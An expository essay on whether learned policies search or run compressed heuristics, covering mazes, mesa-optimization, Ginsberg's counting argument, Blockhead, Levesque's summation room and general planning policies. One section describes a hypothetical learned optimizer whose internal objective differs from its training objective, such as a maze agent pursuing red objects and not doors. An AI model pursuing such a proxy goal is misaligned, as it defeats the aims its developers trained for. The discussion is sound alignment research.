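# Compressed reactive policies and bags of heuristics as alternatives to search

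## Lookup tables, search and the policies in between

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation a system can encounter. It can be implemented as a table, a few lines of code, a planning program or a neural network with billions of learned weights.

A system that acts well in a vast range of situations cannot store an answer for each one, because there are too many. It might search, which means generating possible plans, judging them and taking the best. People often conclude that it must be doing this, but it could instead run a compact policy, built from many learned rules, that handles situations it never met in training without comparing plans. Whether trained networks work this way is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

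### One maze, three policies

A four-by-four maze illustrates the options. A walker starts at S, in the south-west corner, and has to reach the exit X in the north-east corner.

```
+--+--+--+--+
|         X |
+  +--+  +  +
|  |     |  |
+--+  +  +  +
|     |  |  |
+--+  +--+  +
|S    |     |
+--+--+--+--+
```

The builder of this maze went through the cells one at a time and removed either the east or the north wall of each, never both. Cells on the top edge could lose only their east wall, and cells on the east edge only their north wall.

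One way to get the walker out is a lookup table, a policy that stores one entry per situation and shares nothing between entries. Here it has fifteen entries, which give a move for every cell except the exit. Every move is correct for this maze, but the table is useless for any other.

Another way is to follow a short rule and go east if that way is open, otherwise north. The rule works from every cell because the builder left exactly one exit to the east or north from each, and every step in either direction brings the walker closer to the corner. From S, it gives east, north, north, east, north, east. The same rule solves mazes of any size built this way.

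The rule is a heuristic, meaning a simple local rule that responds to some feature of the situation and is often but not always right. It is easy to break. Take the cell that the walker reaches after three moves, brick up its east side and open its west side instead. The only route to the exit now starts with a step west. A walker who follows the rule arrives in that cell, meets walls to the east and north, and stops. (The old table fares no better, though correcting a single entry repairs it.)

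The remaining way is breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start, nearest cells first. Given a routine that reports which neighbouring cells are open, the whole program is short:

```
paths = [[start]]
seen = {start}
while paths:
    path = paths.pop(0)
    if path[-1] == exit: return path
    for cell in open_neighbours(path[-1]):
        if cell not in seen:
            seen.add(cell)
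            paths.append(path + [cell])
```

Three steps from S in the original maze, the program holds two paths, one that turned west into a dead end and one that continued north. It extends the paths it can and drops the rest, and on the sixth step one path reaches X. In the altered maze, the same program returns the new eight-move route. Each path on its list is a candidate plan, meaning a possible sequence of future actions that a system represents in order to evaluate it. Under the working definition, search means generating more than one candidate action or plan, scoring each against an objective and choosing by score. The score here records only whether a path ends at the exit. Because the program extends shorter paths first, the first path to reach the exit is also a shortest route.

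Writers on search also use "heuristic" to mean an estimate of the distance to the goal. In the maze, a natural estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross, which is six at S. A search program can use this estimate to decide which path to extend next, whereas the directional rule involves no search. A "bag of heuristics" is a collection of many rules like the directional one, whose outputs are combined without a single algorithm organising them.

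The table and the directional rule are both reactive policies. A reactive policy computes the next action from the current input, and perhaps a little stored state, without comparing candidate plans. For example, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall has to remember only which way they are facing, and they will reach the exit of any maze without loops, including the altered maze where the directional rule failed. They will walk into dead ends and back out on the way, and they never need to represent a route before taking it.

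In the original maze, the table, the directional rule and the search program give the same move in all fifteen cells. Someone who only watched the walker could not tell which one was in use until the maze changed.

They also differ in description length, the number of bits needed to specify a policy. Each table entry picks one of four moves, which takes two bits, so the table for the small maze takes 30 bits. The directional rule, "go east if open, else go north", is 30 characters, or 240 bits at eight bits a character. The search program takes just under 2,000 bits. The table is the shortest of the three for this maze, but it grows with the number of cells and the other two do not. At twelve cells a side it is longer than the rule, and at 32 a side it is longer than the search program. A table covering every possible arrangement of walls, rather than a single maze, would need about 250 million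 entries even on the four-by-four grid.

A compressed reactive policy is one whose description is far smaller than the table of its answers because it exploits regularities. The directional rule is a compressed reactive policy once the mazes are large, and the regularity it exploits is the builder's habit.

### The argument from compression

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) start from this kind of comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an influential argument that learned systems may end up searching. They ask when training would produce a network that runs its own search. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by adjusting its weights in small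 steps towards a better score, is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta").

The definition concerns how a system works, not what it achieves. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably but optimizes nothing; its designer did the optimizing.

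Their argument begins with tasks on which good performance requires a very complex policy. Other things being equal, training tends to favour simpler learned algorithms, partly because a network of a given size has limited capacity and partly because neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without an added penalty for complexity. Training therefore has some tendency to arrive at a compressed version of the complex policy. A search procedure is a highly compressed version, because the weights need to encode only how to look for an action, not which action to take in each case. A searching network can also work out the important features of its surroundings while it runs, so its weights need to contain less information about them in advance.

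Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary enormously but the broad structure stays the same. Chess, Go and shogi have a huge number of positions, yet one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well across all of them. A network learning random labels would gain nothing, because they have no regularity to exploit.

They also use a maze example, in which the training task contains a single maze and the learned program has to output a path through it. If the maze is long and complicated enough, a list of its turns takes more bits than a general path-finding program. A training process that selected for short programs might then produce a solver for all mazes, even though it trained on only one. The arithmetic above supports this, at least for a table compared with search, since the general program starts to take fewer bits to specify than the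 table at around 32 cells a side.

Short programs can be slow, however. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger described this as a tradeoff between space and time. A lookup table that behaves exactly like an optimizer is enormous but fast, because acting takes one retrieval. The optimizer is small but slow, because it has to generate and compare options each time. The argument therefore depends on training selecting more strongly for short length than for short running time.

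### What the argument leaves open

Even if all of this is right, it rules out only a lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a tabular model, which learns the output for every input independently, will never be a mesa-optimizer. A policy that is not a table must exploit regularities somehow, but search is only one way to do that. They are careful about this, describing the compressed policy as one that uses general features of the task and a mesa-optimizer as "an example of such a policy".

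The hand-on-wall rule for mazes is another example. It solves every maze without loops and takes about a line to write down, so it is shorter than breadth-first search. If training selected the shortest program that solves such mazes, it could well select wall-following. One could object that wall-following is itself a search carried out on foot, but that depends on how "search" is defined. A stronger objection is that wall-following enters dead ends and can circle forever in a maze with loops, so a task that required shortest paths or included loops would rule it out. That seems right, and it means that whether a preference for short programs leads to search depends on the task and on what other short programs can solve it.

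Hubinger and colleagues accept that training can produce a policy that relies on neither a lookup table nor search. Simple rules can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to produce an optimizer for it, though this is a weak example because the game is also small enough for a table. Their broader point concerns the many models of the time for which developers spent vastly more computation on training than on running the result. For these, they thought it generally favourable for the base optimizer to do most of the optimization work in advance, leaving "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics". On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. From the outside they plainly seemed to be trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that internally they had a lot of heuristics, not very much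 search and no very coherent objective. Dota 2 is far too varied for a lookup table, so if the guess is right, heuristics can handle a demanding task without much search.

Past search may have done much to shape such heuristics, even though they do no search themselves. *clarifying mesa optimization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably runs no elaborate tree search in that second and relies on habits of judgement shaped by years of slower calculation. This is an example of amortization, which means doing heavy computation during training so that a function that needs much less computation can approximate the results at run time. Another post there, *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, suggests that for a fixed amount of compute, the best program may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

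Whether a policy searches or relies on heuristics matters for inner alignment, the problem of getting a mesa-optimizer's own objective to match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the doors were blue, it might navigate competently to other red objects instead. A bag of heuristics has no single stored objective that could be wrong in this way, so its failures would probably be more piecemeal, and a researcher looking for a stored goal might not find one.

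### Looking inside a network

Behaviour on familiar inputs cannot settle which kind of policy a network has learned, so much of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide its methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Linear probes are an observational method. A probe is a simple classifier, trained separately to read some fact off the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports probes that reconstructed the walls of a maze from a single vector of activations inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Activation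 patching tests for use by copying an activation from one forward pass, a single run from input to output, into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If replacing an activation with its counterpart from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. Ablation is a blunter intervention, in which the experimenter overwrites an activation and sees what the network can no longer do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists variants that use zero, an average or a random value as the replacement. Changing one place at a time can miss interactions between places, a weakness that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measured in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, a predicted interaction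 between two places was over ten times more visible when the experimenters patched both at once. One would expect such interactions in a policy made of many small rules acting together.

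## What the counting argument against tables proves

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, gave something closer to a proof that no system can store an answer for every situation than the usual appeal to a very large number. He was attacking an approach to robotics that Marcel Schoppers had named universal planning, in which a designer works out in advance what a robot should do in every situation it might meet, so that the robot only has to read its sensors and react. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, which makes it a policy that never outputs "stop and plan". He concluded that such policies are too big to write down for any interesting world, and that a robot has "to look, to think, and only then to leap".

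### Counting policies and circuits

Suppose a robot has n sensors, each reading 0 or 1. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings together determine what the robot should do, so there are 2^n situations. If the robot also has a actuators, each either on or off, a policy picks one of 2^a combinations in each situation, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible policies. With three sensors and one actuator, there are 8 situations and 256 policies. With five sensors and still one actuator, there are 32 situations and more than four billion policies.

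Ginsberg then counts the machines that could implement them. He takes a machine to be a circuit of g logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. A gate can receive four combinations of inputs and gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are 16 types of gate. Every gate input takes its signal from one of the n sensors or one of the g gates, which leaves g + n choices, and the same is true of every actuator. A designer has 2g gate inputs and a actuators to connect. The totals are:

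```
policies:            (2^a)^(2^n)
circuits, at most:   16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

If there are fewer circuits than policies, some policies have no circuit of that size. The break-even point comes from setting the two totals equal and taking logarithms to base 2. For a single actuator, this gives:

```
4g + (2g + 1) × log2(g + n) = 2^n
```

With 20 sensors, the right-hand side is 1,048,576, and the left-hand side reaches 1,048,561 when g is 30,985. So the policy needs about 31,000 gates. With 40 sensors, it needs about 15.3 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

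These figures apply to nearly all policies. Circuits with 30,000 gates, slightly below the break-even point for 20 sensors, can implement at most one policy in 2^36,000.

The equation also shows why clever wiring does not help. Its left-hand side is the number of bits it takes to write the circuit down: four for the type of each gate and, with 20 sensors, about 15 for the source of each input, or 34 bits a gate. At that rate 31,000 gates take about a million bits. A lookup table for the same policy takes one bit for each of the 2^20 situations, which is also about a million. For a typical policy, then, a circuit is the table in another format. (Ginsberg describes the number of gates as on the order of 2^n. The growth is a little slower, because each connection takes more bits to specify in a bigger circuit.)

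Accepting an approximate policy does not remove the need for a very large circuit. Ginsberg considers a robot that moves 1.5 inches when the ideal distance is 1.6, and replies that the problem remains even if the circuit only has to decide whether to act at all. The single-actuator figures above are for that decision. Tolerating outright mistakes does not help much either. By a similar count, a circuit that gave the right answer in 90 per cent of situations would still need around 17,000 gates for a typical policy on 20 sensors.

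### The count applies to planners too

Ginsberg noticed that the same argument seems to show that planning is impossible, because a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates.

There are only about 2^b programs of b bits, so a typical policy for 20 sensors needs a program of about a million bits, whatever that program does and however long it runs. The breadth-first search program for the maze took just under 2,000 bits, and no program of that size can implement a typical policy, whether or not it searches.

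Ginsberg answered that he had an "intuitive sense" that people solve planning problems by working out what to do, and he thought it reasonable to hope that programs could do the same. He added that this depended partly on the environment behaving predictably, and that the argument would fail in a world without order.

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), a reply in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, took up that admission. Chapman argued that the count concerns arbitrary functions and has nothing in particular to do with sensors and actions. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit exponential in the number of pixels, or that business data processing takes work exponential in the number of records. Both conclusions are false because these tasks are not arbitrary functions. Many inputs never occur, and a program can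 sort the rest into categories with fairly little computation. If regularities in the world let planners avoid this exponential growth, they can do the same for systems that do not plan.

Short programs of every kind, including those that search, can implement only a tiny fraction of all policies. This seems decisive against using the count as an argument for search. The relevant question is whether that fraction includes the policies people care about.

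Ginsberg doubted that reactive policies for real tasks could be compressed, for reasons that do not depend on the counting argument. He observed that the best move in a chess position is likely to be very different if one piece is moved by a square. The rules of chess are short, so a program that searches through future positions can be short too. A reactive policy can be short only if the correct actions follow a regular pattern, and they may be very irregular even in a task with simple rules. Ginsberg thought that anyone proposing universal plans needed to argue that real tasks were not like this, and that Schoppers had not yet done so.

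### Blockhead

In Ginsberg's test case, a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks on a table so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9!, or 362,880, possible arrangements, and he thought a policy covering them all would be impractical unless the robot's sensors gave unusually helpful information.

Chapman wrote a program for the problem in a day and called it Blockhead. It shares its design with Pengi, a program that he and Philip Agre had built to play a video game. Blockhead's central system is a circuit of 152 gates that gets its information about the blocks from a visual system. The visual system maintains a handful of markers, which are pointers to places in the image. For each marker, it reports whether the place holds a block, the table or empty space, and what letter is on the block if there is one. It also reports whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit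 receives no information about anything without a marker on it, so it never has a full description of the blocks.

The circuit can trigger four operations on markers. "Warp" moves one marker to another marker's location, and "walk" moves a marker a set distance in a set direction. "Jump" moves a marker to the next object in some direction, or reports failure if there is no object that way. "Find" places a marker on a location with a given property, such as a block with a particular letter.

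Chapman made the task slightly more general, so that Blockhead copies whichever stack is furthest to the right. It goes about this as follows:

1. Find any block and walk the marker down until it reaches the table, then up one. Jump right until the jump fails. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Read the letter there and find a block with the same letter, using a second marker.
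3. Warp a third marker to that block and walk it up until it reaches empty space, then down one. If the second and third markers coincide, nothing is on top of the block. If they do not, move the top block to the table and repeat this step.
4. Put the block in place, on the table if it is the first and on top of the growing copy if it is not.
5. Walk the first marker up one block. If it is now over empty space, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

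A fourth marker stays on the table and a fifth marks the top of the copy. Chapman demonstrated the program on 45 blocks, which have 45! arrangements, or about 10^56, and he reports that it acts correctly in every one. By Ginsberg's formula, a typical policy over that many situations would need more than 10^53 gates, even with a single actuator.

Blockhead manages with so few because it ignores almost all of the differences between situations. When it digs out a block, the identity of the blocks on top doesn't matter, since they all go on the table. Chapman blamed the apparent difficulty of the problem on the usual way of representing it, as a database recording which block is on which. A system that starts from such a database has to deal with 10^56 states.

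The task also doesn't require Blockhead to look ahead. There is always room on the table, so clearing a block never makes a later step impossible, and no block has to move more than twice. Blockhead doesn't have to use the fewest possible moves either. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding some plan for problems of this type is easy, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of blocks grows.

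### Whether 152 gates is a fair count

The figure of 152 leaves out the visual system, which Chapman admits he simplified. In principle the system takes an image as input, but in practice it reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation's data. A fair count would include at least a circuit for "find". Suppose the blocks can occupy any cell of a 45-by-45 grid. Comparing a six-bit label with the contents of one cell takes 11 gates, so comparing it with all 2,025 cells takes about 22,000, plus some more to pick out a single match. The total is therefore in the tens of thousands, even without processing a real camera image. This is far more than 152 but still far less than 10^53, and the circuit for "find" grows with the size of the grid rather than with the number of arrangements.

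The markers are a form of memory, which Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan does not allow. Chapman gives this as a second reason why the count does not apply to his programs. He cites a result by John Tsotsos that vision without stored state or limits on possible inputs would need exponentially large circuits, whereas with a small amount of state the circuits need only grow linearly with the number of pixels. He even calls it a misapprehension that Pengi is reactive, because it can respond differently to identical sensor readings. The working definition of a reactive policy permits a little stored state, and Blockhead seems to fit it. Five markers that could each be at any of a thousand points hold about 50 bits. Recording one of 45! arrangements takes 186 bits, so the markers cannot store a copy of the scene.

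"Find" also searches in a sense, since it looks through the blocks for one with the right letter. But it compares blocks present in the scene with a description. Blockhead never represents a future arrangement of the blocks, so it has no candidate plans to compare.

Ginsberg had already raised a more serious worry about sensors. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for the fruitcake problem, but only by giving his system sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first to clear another. Ginsberg remarked that it is hardly surprising that a plan exists with sensors like these. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now", and whatever produced the report would have done all the planning. He made a similar complaint about an architecture by Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, whose perception component could carry out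 arbitrary computations, including planning, before it passed anything on.

The complaint is a good test for any supposed reactive policy, including a neural network whose early layers might be doing the planning. Blockhead mostly passes, because walking a marker or finding a labelled object is useful for many tasks, and none of the four operations outputs which block to move. Chapman argues that human vision has similar operations, except for reading letters directly, and he says colours could replace the letters.

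Chapman's examples are less convincing as models of general competence. He concedes that Pengi works in only one domain, does not improve with practice and cannot recognize certain kinds of novelty. In a story from Ginsberg's article, someone is trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few rounds, a person might carry both blocks over together, or shut the baby in the bathroom. Blockhead's only action is putting one thing on another, and its routine could not produce such a change of approach. Chapman accepts that many tasks require people to make and use plans, though he thinks AI researchers have misunderstood how people do it.

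### Reaction plans as caches

Schoppers defended universal plans on different grounds. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) describes them as a cache, a store of ready-made responses that saves working each one out again. This is the same tradeoff between space and time. Schoppers thought Ginsberg had argued for one extreme, with little storage and much computation at run time. He disliked both extremes but was willing to use more storage.

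He also specified that the cache holds reactions for *classes* of situations. Such a cache is not strictly a lookup table, and its size depends on the number of classes. Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) rejected Ginsberg's estimate because it assumes that the sensors are independent. He recalculated it for w situations that can actually occur and found that plan size should grow on average in proportion to w / log w. Plans for the blocks world would still be enormous at that rate, because N blocks have about N^N arrangements, but actual universal plans for it grow only as N^3. For 45 blocks, N^N is about 10^74 and N^3 is 91,125.

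Schoppers attributes the difference to variables. A rule such as "if y is on x and you need x, move y to the table" applies to any pair of blocks. Without variables, a designer would have to write a separate rule for each of the 1,980 ordered pairs of 45 blocks. Later work on general policies, which are meant to solve every problem in a class regardless of the number of objects, also relies on variables.

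Ginsberg did not object to caches themselves. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He believed that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted this distinction. In his original article, he had argued against complete coverage but had explicitly declined to argue that preparing for every reasonably likely contingency was impractical. He also accepted quick, approximate policies for tasks like video games, but doubted that they would be adequate for tasks where thinking longer ought to improve the result.

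Ginsberg and Schoppers therefore disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, praised the ingenuity of both but judged that, by formal standards, their papers did not settle the question. Ginsberg had proved a result about arbitrary policies, while Schoppers had shown that policies for one structured world can be small. Jonsson and his co-authors then proved limits on small, fast policies for planning problems in general, under a standard assumption about computational complexity.

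### The summation room

Addition is a clearer example of a task that no table can handle but a short procedure can. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) uses it to answer John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. Levesque asks what such a book would have to be like, and replaces Chinese with arithmetic so that the question has a definite answer.

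His summation room contains a person who cannot add. The person receives messages, each listing twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to send back the total. Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and so on through the twentieth, then copies out the total printed there.

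Book A has 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. Shortening the book does not rescue it. If it held 10^20 entries, which he considered the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, the chance of finding a random list in it would be one in 10^180. (A cache does much better where the same few inputs keep coming up, but a random list of numbers is not such a case.)

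Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sums of single digits and four short procedures:

- PROC1 looks up the sum of two digits in the table.
- PROC2 uses PROC1 three times to add a digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 158, it looks up 7 and 8 and gets 15, so it keeps the 5 and carries the 1. It looks up 1 and 5 and gets 06, then 1 and 0 and gets 01, and the answer is 165.
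- PROC3 uses PROC2 twenty times to add up a column of twenty digits, starting from whatever the previous column carried over.
- PROC4 uses PROC3 on each of the ten columns, from right to left, and writes down the total.

The person makes 600 lookups in a table of 100 sums and gets the right answer for any of the 10^200 possible lists. They never consider two possible answers and choose between them.

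Levesque describes two other books that lie between these. Book D works like Book B but handles two columns at a time, with a table for pairs of two-digit numbers. Book C relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers.

| Book | Sums stored in advance | Sums looked up for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^200 | 1 |
| C | 10^20 | 20, plus the carries |
| D | 10,000 | about 300 |
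| B | 100 | 600 |

All four books contain a table. Books B, C and D use theirs repeatedly on parts of the problem and combine the results, which is why Levesque counts them as ways of adding. He would not count someone as adding if they had memorised the 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers and only ever had to add two such numbers, because nothing in that single lookup carries over to longer lists.

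Levesque wants to show that a person who has learned Book B knows how to add. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes that tables are so different, arguing that a gigantic table of conversational replies might just be an intelligent program that some automatic process had optimized into a table. Such a table would be amortization taken to its limit. But this disagreement is about whether a table could have a mind, and it does not make Book A any easier to build.

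Ginsberg offered a choice between storing every answer and doing some inference at run time, and the second option does not require search. Book B performs 600 steps of inference at run time without comparing alternatives, so "to look, to think, and only then to leap" describes it as well as it describes a planner. The counting argument rules out Book A and anything else that stores its answers without exploiting structure, but it does not establish whether a given task has a Book B. Addition has one because the same carrying rule works in every column, and stacking blocks has one because the same clearing routine works on every pile.

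## How a few rules can cover unlimited situations

Planning researchers formalize such procedures as general policies, each meant for a whole class of problems. The problems in a class share a domain, which fixes the kinds of action available and the properties and relations that describe a state, but they can differ in their objects, starting arrangement and goal. For example, block-stacking problems with a robot gripper form one class, whether they involve five blocks or five million. No lookup table could cover all of these problems, because the class has infinitely many states.

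### Features and rules

A general policy responds to features of the state, which are functions that assign a value to every state of every problem in the class. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) uses Boolean features, which are true or false, and numerical features, which are whole numbers from zero upwards. For example, the number of blocks above block A is a numerical feature. It has a value however many blocks there are, so a rule about it applies to problems with any number of blocks.

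Each rule pairs a condition with a required change in the features over the next action. The condition can require a Boolean feature to be true or false, or a numerical feature to be zero or above zero, but it cannot distinguish between positive values such as three and four. The required change can be for a Boolean feature to become true or false, or for a numerical feature to rise or fall by any amount. A question mark means a feature may change or stay the same, and any feature the rule does not list must keep its value. The policy allows an action if, for at least one rule, the condition holds before the action and the features then change as required.

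Policies stay small because their conditions are coarse. A single numerical feature has infinitely many possible values, but *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning* (2018), also by Bonet and Geffner, points out that k features give only 2^k combinations if each number counts only as zero or positive.

### Clearing a block

Bonet and Geffner's simplest example is the class of problems in which the goal is to clear a given block A, so that nothing stands on it. The gripper can hold one block at a time. The policy uses two features: H is true when the gripper is holding a block, and n is the number of blocks above A. It has two rules:

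```
{not H, n > 0}  →  {H, n decreases}
{H}             →  {not H}
```

Under the first rule, an empty gripper picks up a block from above A. Under the second, a full gripper puts its block down, and since the rule does not list n, the block must not go back on top of A. Suppose there are six blocks in two towers:

```
 D
 C
 A     F
 B     E
---------
```

| State | H | n | Legal actions | Actions that fit a rule |
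|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | 2 | pick up D or F | pick up D |
| D in the gripper | true | 1 | put D on C, on F or on the table | put D on F or on the table |
| D on the table | false | 1 | pick up C, D or F | pick up C |
| C in the gripper | true | 0 | A is clear | |

When two actions fit, as in the second row, the policy may take either, so both must work. If the gripper starts empty and n blocks are above A, the policy clears A in 2n − 1 actions.

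Twenty blocks can form a single tower in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10^18, and allowing several towers raises the number of arrangements to about 3.3 × 10^20. A lookup table would need an entry for each arrangement. The two rules depend only on whether H is true and whether n is zero, which gives four cases. The first rule covers one case and the second covers two. In the fourth, the gripper is empty and n is zero, so A is already clear.

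Part of the brevity comes from n, which counts the blocks from which a chain of "is on" relations leads down to the block named in the goal. Using n could raise the same objection as the sensors in Nilsson's fruitcake plan, which identified the block to move. But n does not identify an action, and its definition is short. Nobody designed it for this task, either. Bonet and Geffner's program mechanically combined the domain's own relations to build a pool of 13,579 features, then selected two.

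### Why the policy has to stop

Every run of this policy must end. The first rule turns H from false to true and the second turns it back, so the two must alternate, and an infinite run would use the first rule infinitely often. But each use of the first rule lowers n by at least one, and neither rule raises it. Since n is a whole number that cannot go below zero, the first rule can be used only finitely many times.

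This argument depends only on the form of the rules, so it would still hold if H meant "the light is on" and n counted unread letters. Researchers call this property structural termination, and it holds for every problem in the class. Changing one rule can remove it. If the second rule becomes {H} → {not H, n?}, the gripper may put D back on C, pick it up again and repeat this without end.

A policy can terminate without reaching the goal, as a policy with no rules does. Bonet and Geffner show that a policy solves a class of problems if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic on every problem in the class. A closed policy allows at least one action in every state it reaches where the goal has not been reached but still can be. A safe policy never enters a dead end, and an acyclic policy has no infinite runs. The block-clearing policy meets all three conditions. If the gripper is empty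 and n is above zero, it can pick up the top block of A's tower, which lowers n. If the gripper is full, it can put the block on the table, which always has room, without changing n. There are no dead ends, because the gripper can undo any move. The two rules therefore solve the problem for any number of blocks.

With more features, the termination argument can proceed in layers. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B. Bonet and Geffner's policy for this domain uses three features: whether the robot is in room A, the number m of balls it holds, and the number n of balls left in room A.

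```
{n > 0}             →  {n decreases, m?}
{m > 0}             →  {m decreases}
{in A, m > 0}       →  {not in A}
{not in A, m = 0}   →  {in A}
```

No rule raises n, so n can change only finitely many times. After n's last change, the first rule is never used again, and no other rule raises m, so m eventually stops changing too. From then on, the robot can leave room A or return to it, but not both, because leaving requires m to be positive and returning requires it to be zero. Every rule changes something, so the run ends. The standard SIEVE algorithm checks structural termination automatically, in time exponential in the number of features. Bonet and Geffner's layered test is slightly weaker but runs in polynomial time, which let them build it into the learning process.

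### Registers and modes

Counting features treat objects as interchangeable, but some tasks require a policy to stay with one object for several steps. Bonet, Drexler and Geffner (2024), in *On Policy Reuse*, add two kinds of memory for this. A register holds a single object so that features and actions can refer to it. A memory state records the current stage of the procedure, and each rule applies in only one memory state. They relate registers to the visual markers of Chapman's Blockhead.

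Ferry is a standard domain in which a boat that carries one car at a time has to bring every car to its destination. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, describe a Ferry policy that keeps the next car to move in a register and cycles through modes for selecting, boarding, crossing and unloading. Spelled out in words, such a policy could run like this:

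1. *Selecting:* put any car that is not at its destination into the register. Switch to boarding.
2. *Boarding:* sail to the car in the register, unless the boat is already there, and take it on board. Switch to crossing.
3. *Crossing:* sail to that car's destination. Switch to unloading.
4. *Unloading:* put the car ashore. Switch to selecting.

"The next car to move" refers to a different car on each round, so the same instructions work for any number of cars. Each round reduces the number of misplaced cars by one, so the policy terminates. The register and the mode, like Blockhead's markers, are too small to hold a copy of the scene. With 1,461 objects, they take 13 bits together.

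The policy may select any misplaced car, so every choice has to lead to success. Every choice does in Ferry, because moving one car never blocks another. In domains where only some choices work, Drexler and colleagues use a different kind of rule that permits backtracking, which reintroduces search.

Registers can also replace complicated features. For the goal of putting block x on block y, Bonet and colleagues first give a policy that counts the blocks above x and y. They then give a policy that uses two registers instead of counting. It marks whichever of x and y has something on it, moves a second marker up the tower one block at a time to the top, and removes the top block. This policy has 14 rules and nine modes, compared with four rules for the first, but each of its features depends only on the marked block and its neighbours. Modes are also useful without registers. In the same paper,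 a policy for three-peg Towers of Hanoi uses two modes to record whether the smallest disk moves next.

### The one-step check

The first block-clearing rule requires H to become true and n to fall, but it does not name an action that would do this. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) defines a general policy as a relation between states and the states that may follow them, so a program following one may have to list the legal actions, use a model of their effects to work out the state each would produce, compute that state's features and pick an action that fits the rule.

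This seems to be search under a literal reading of the working definition. The program generates several candidate actions and judges each by whether it passes, just as the breadth-first program in the maze judged its paths by a pass-or-fail score. But it looks only one action ahead. With 20 blocks there are never more than 20 legal actions at a time, so clearing a block with 19 others above it takes 37 actions and at most 740 checks. For a planner that looked at whole sequences, the number of candidates would multiply with each further step.

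Bonet and colleagues remove even this check by adding rules that name an action and its arguments, such as "put the block in the gripper on the table". They call the resulting policy "model-free" because it never has to generate successor states. It can also use simpler features. The earlier version needed a feature for whether the marked block was above x or y, partly to stop the gripper from putting the block back there. An explicit instruction to use the table makes that feature unnecessary.

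Rules that specify changes can have shorter conditions because the check already excludes illegal actions. The first Gripper rule applies whenever balls remain in room A, and its condition does not mention the robot's location. When the robot is in room B, no legal action lowers n, so the rule has no effect. If the rule instead named the action "pick up a ball from room A", its condition would have to include the robot's location, or the program would have to find out that the action was illegal.

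General policies that name their actions are therefore reactive, while those that specify changes are reactive only if the definition allows one-step checks. In a domain like blocks world, a programmer can often rewrite policies of the second kind to name actions instead.

### Learning the rules

Programs can learn general policies from small problems. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) summarises the original method. A program generates a large pool of features from the domain's predicates and writes a logical theory about all the state transitions in a few training problems. Bonet and Geffner describe the theory as having one proposition for whether each transition is good and one for whether the policy uses each feature. Its constraints ensure that the policy is closed, safe and acyclic on the training problems. A solver then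 looks for the solution with the simplest set of features. This preference for simplicity makes the policy likely to work on other problems, and Bonet and Geffner report that relaxing it yields policies that do not generalise well. Compression helps here because a few simple features can encode little detail specific to the training problems.

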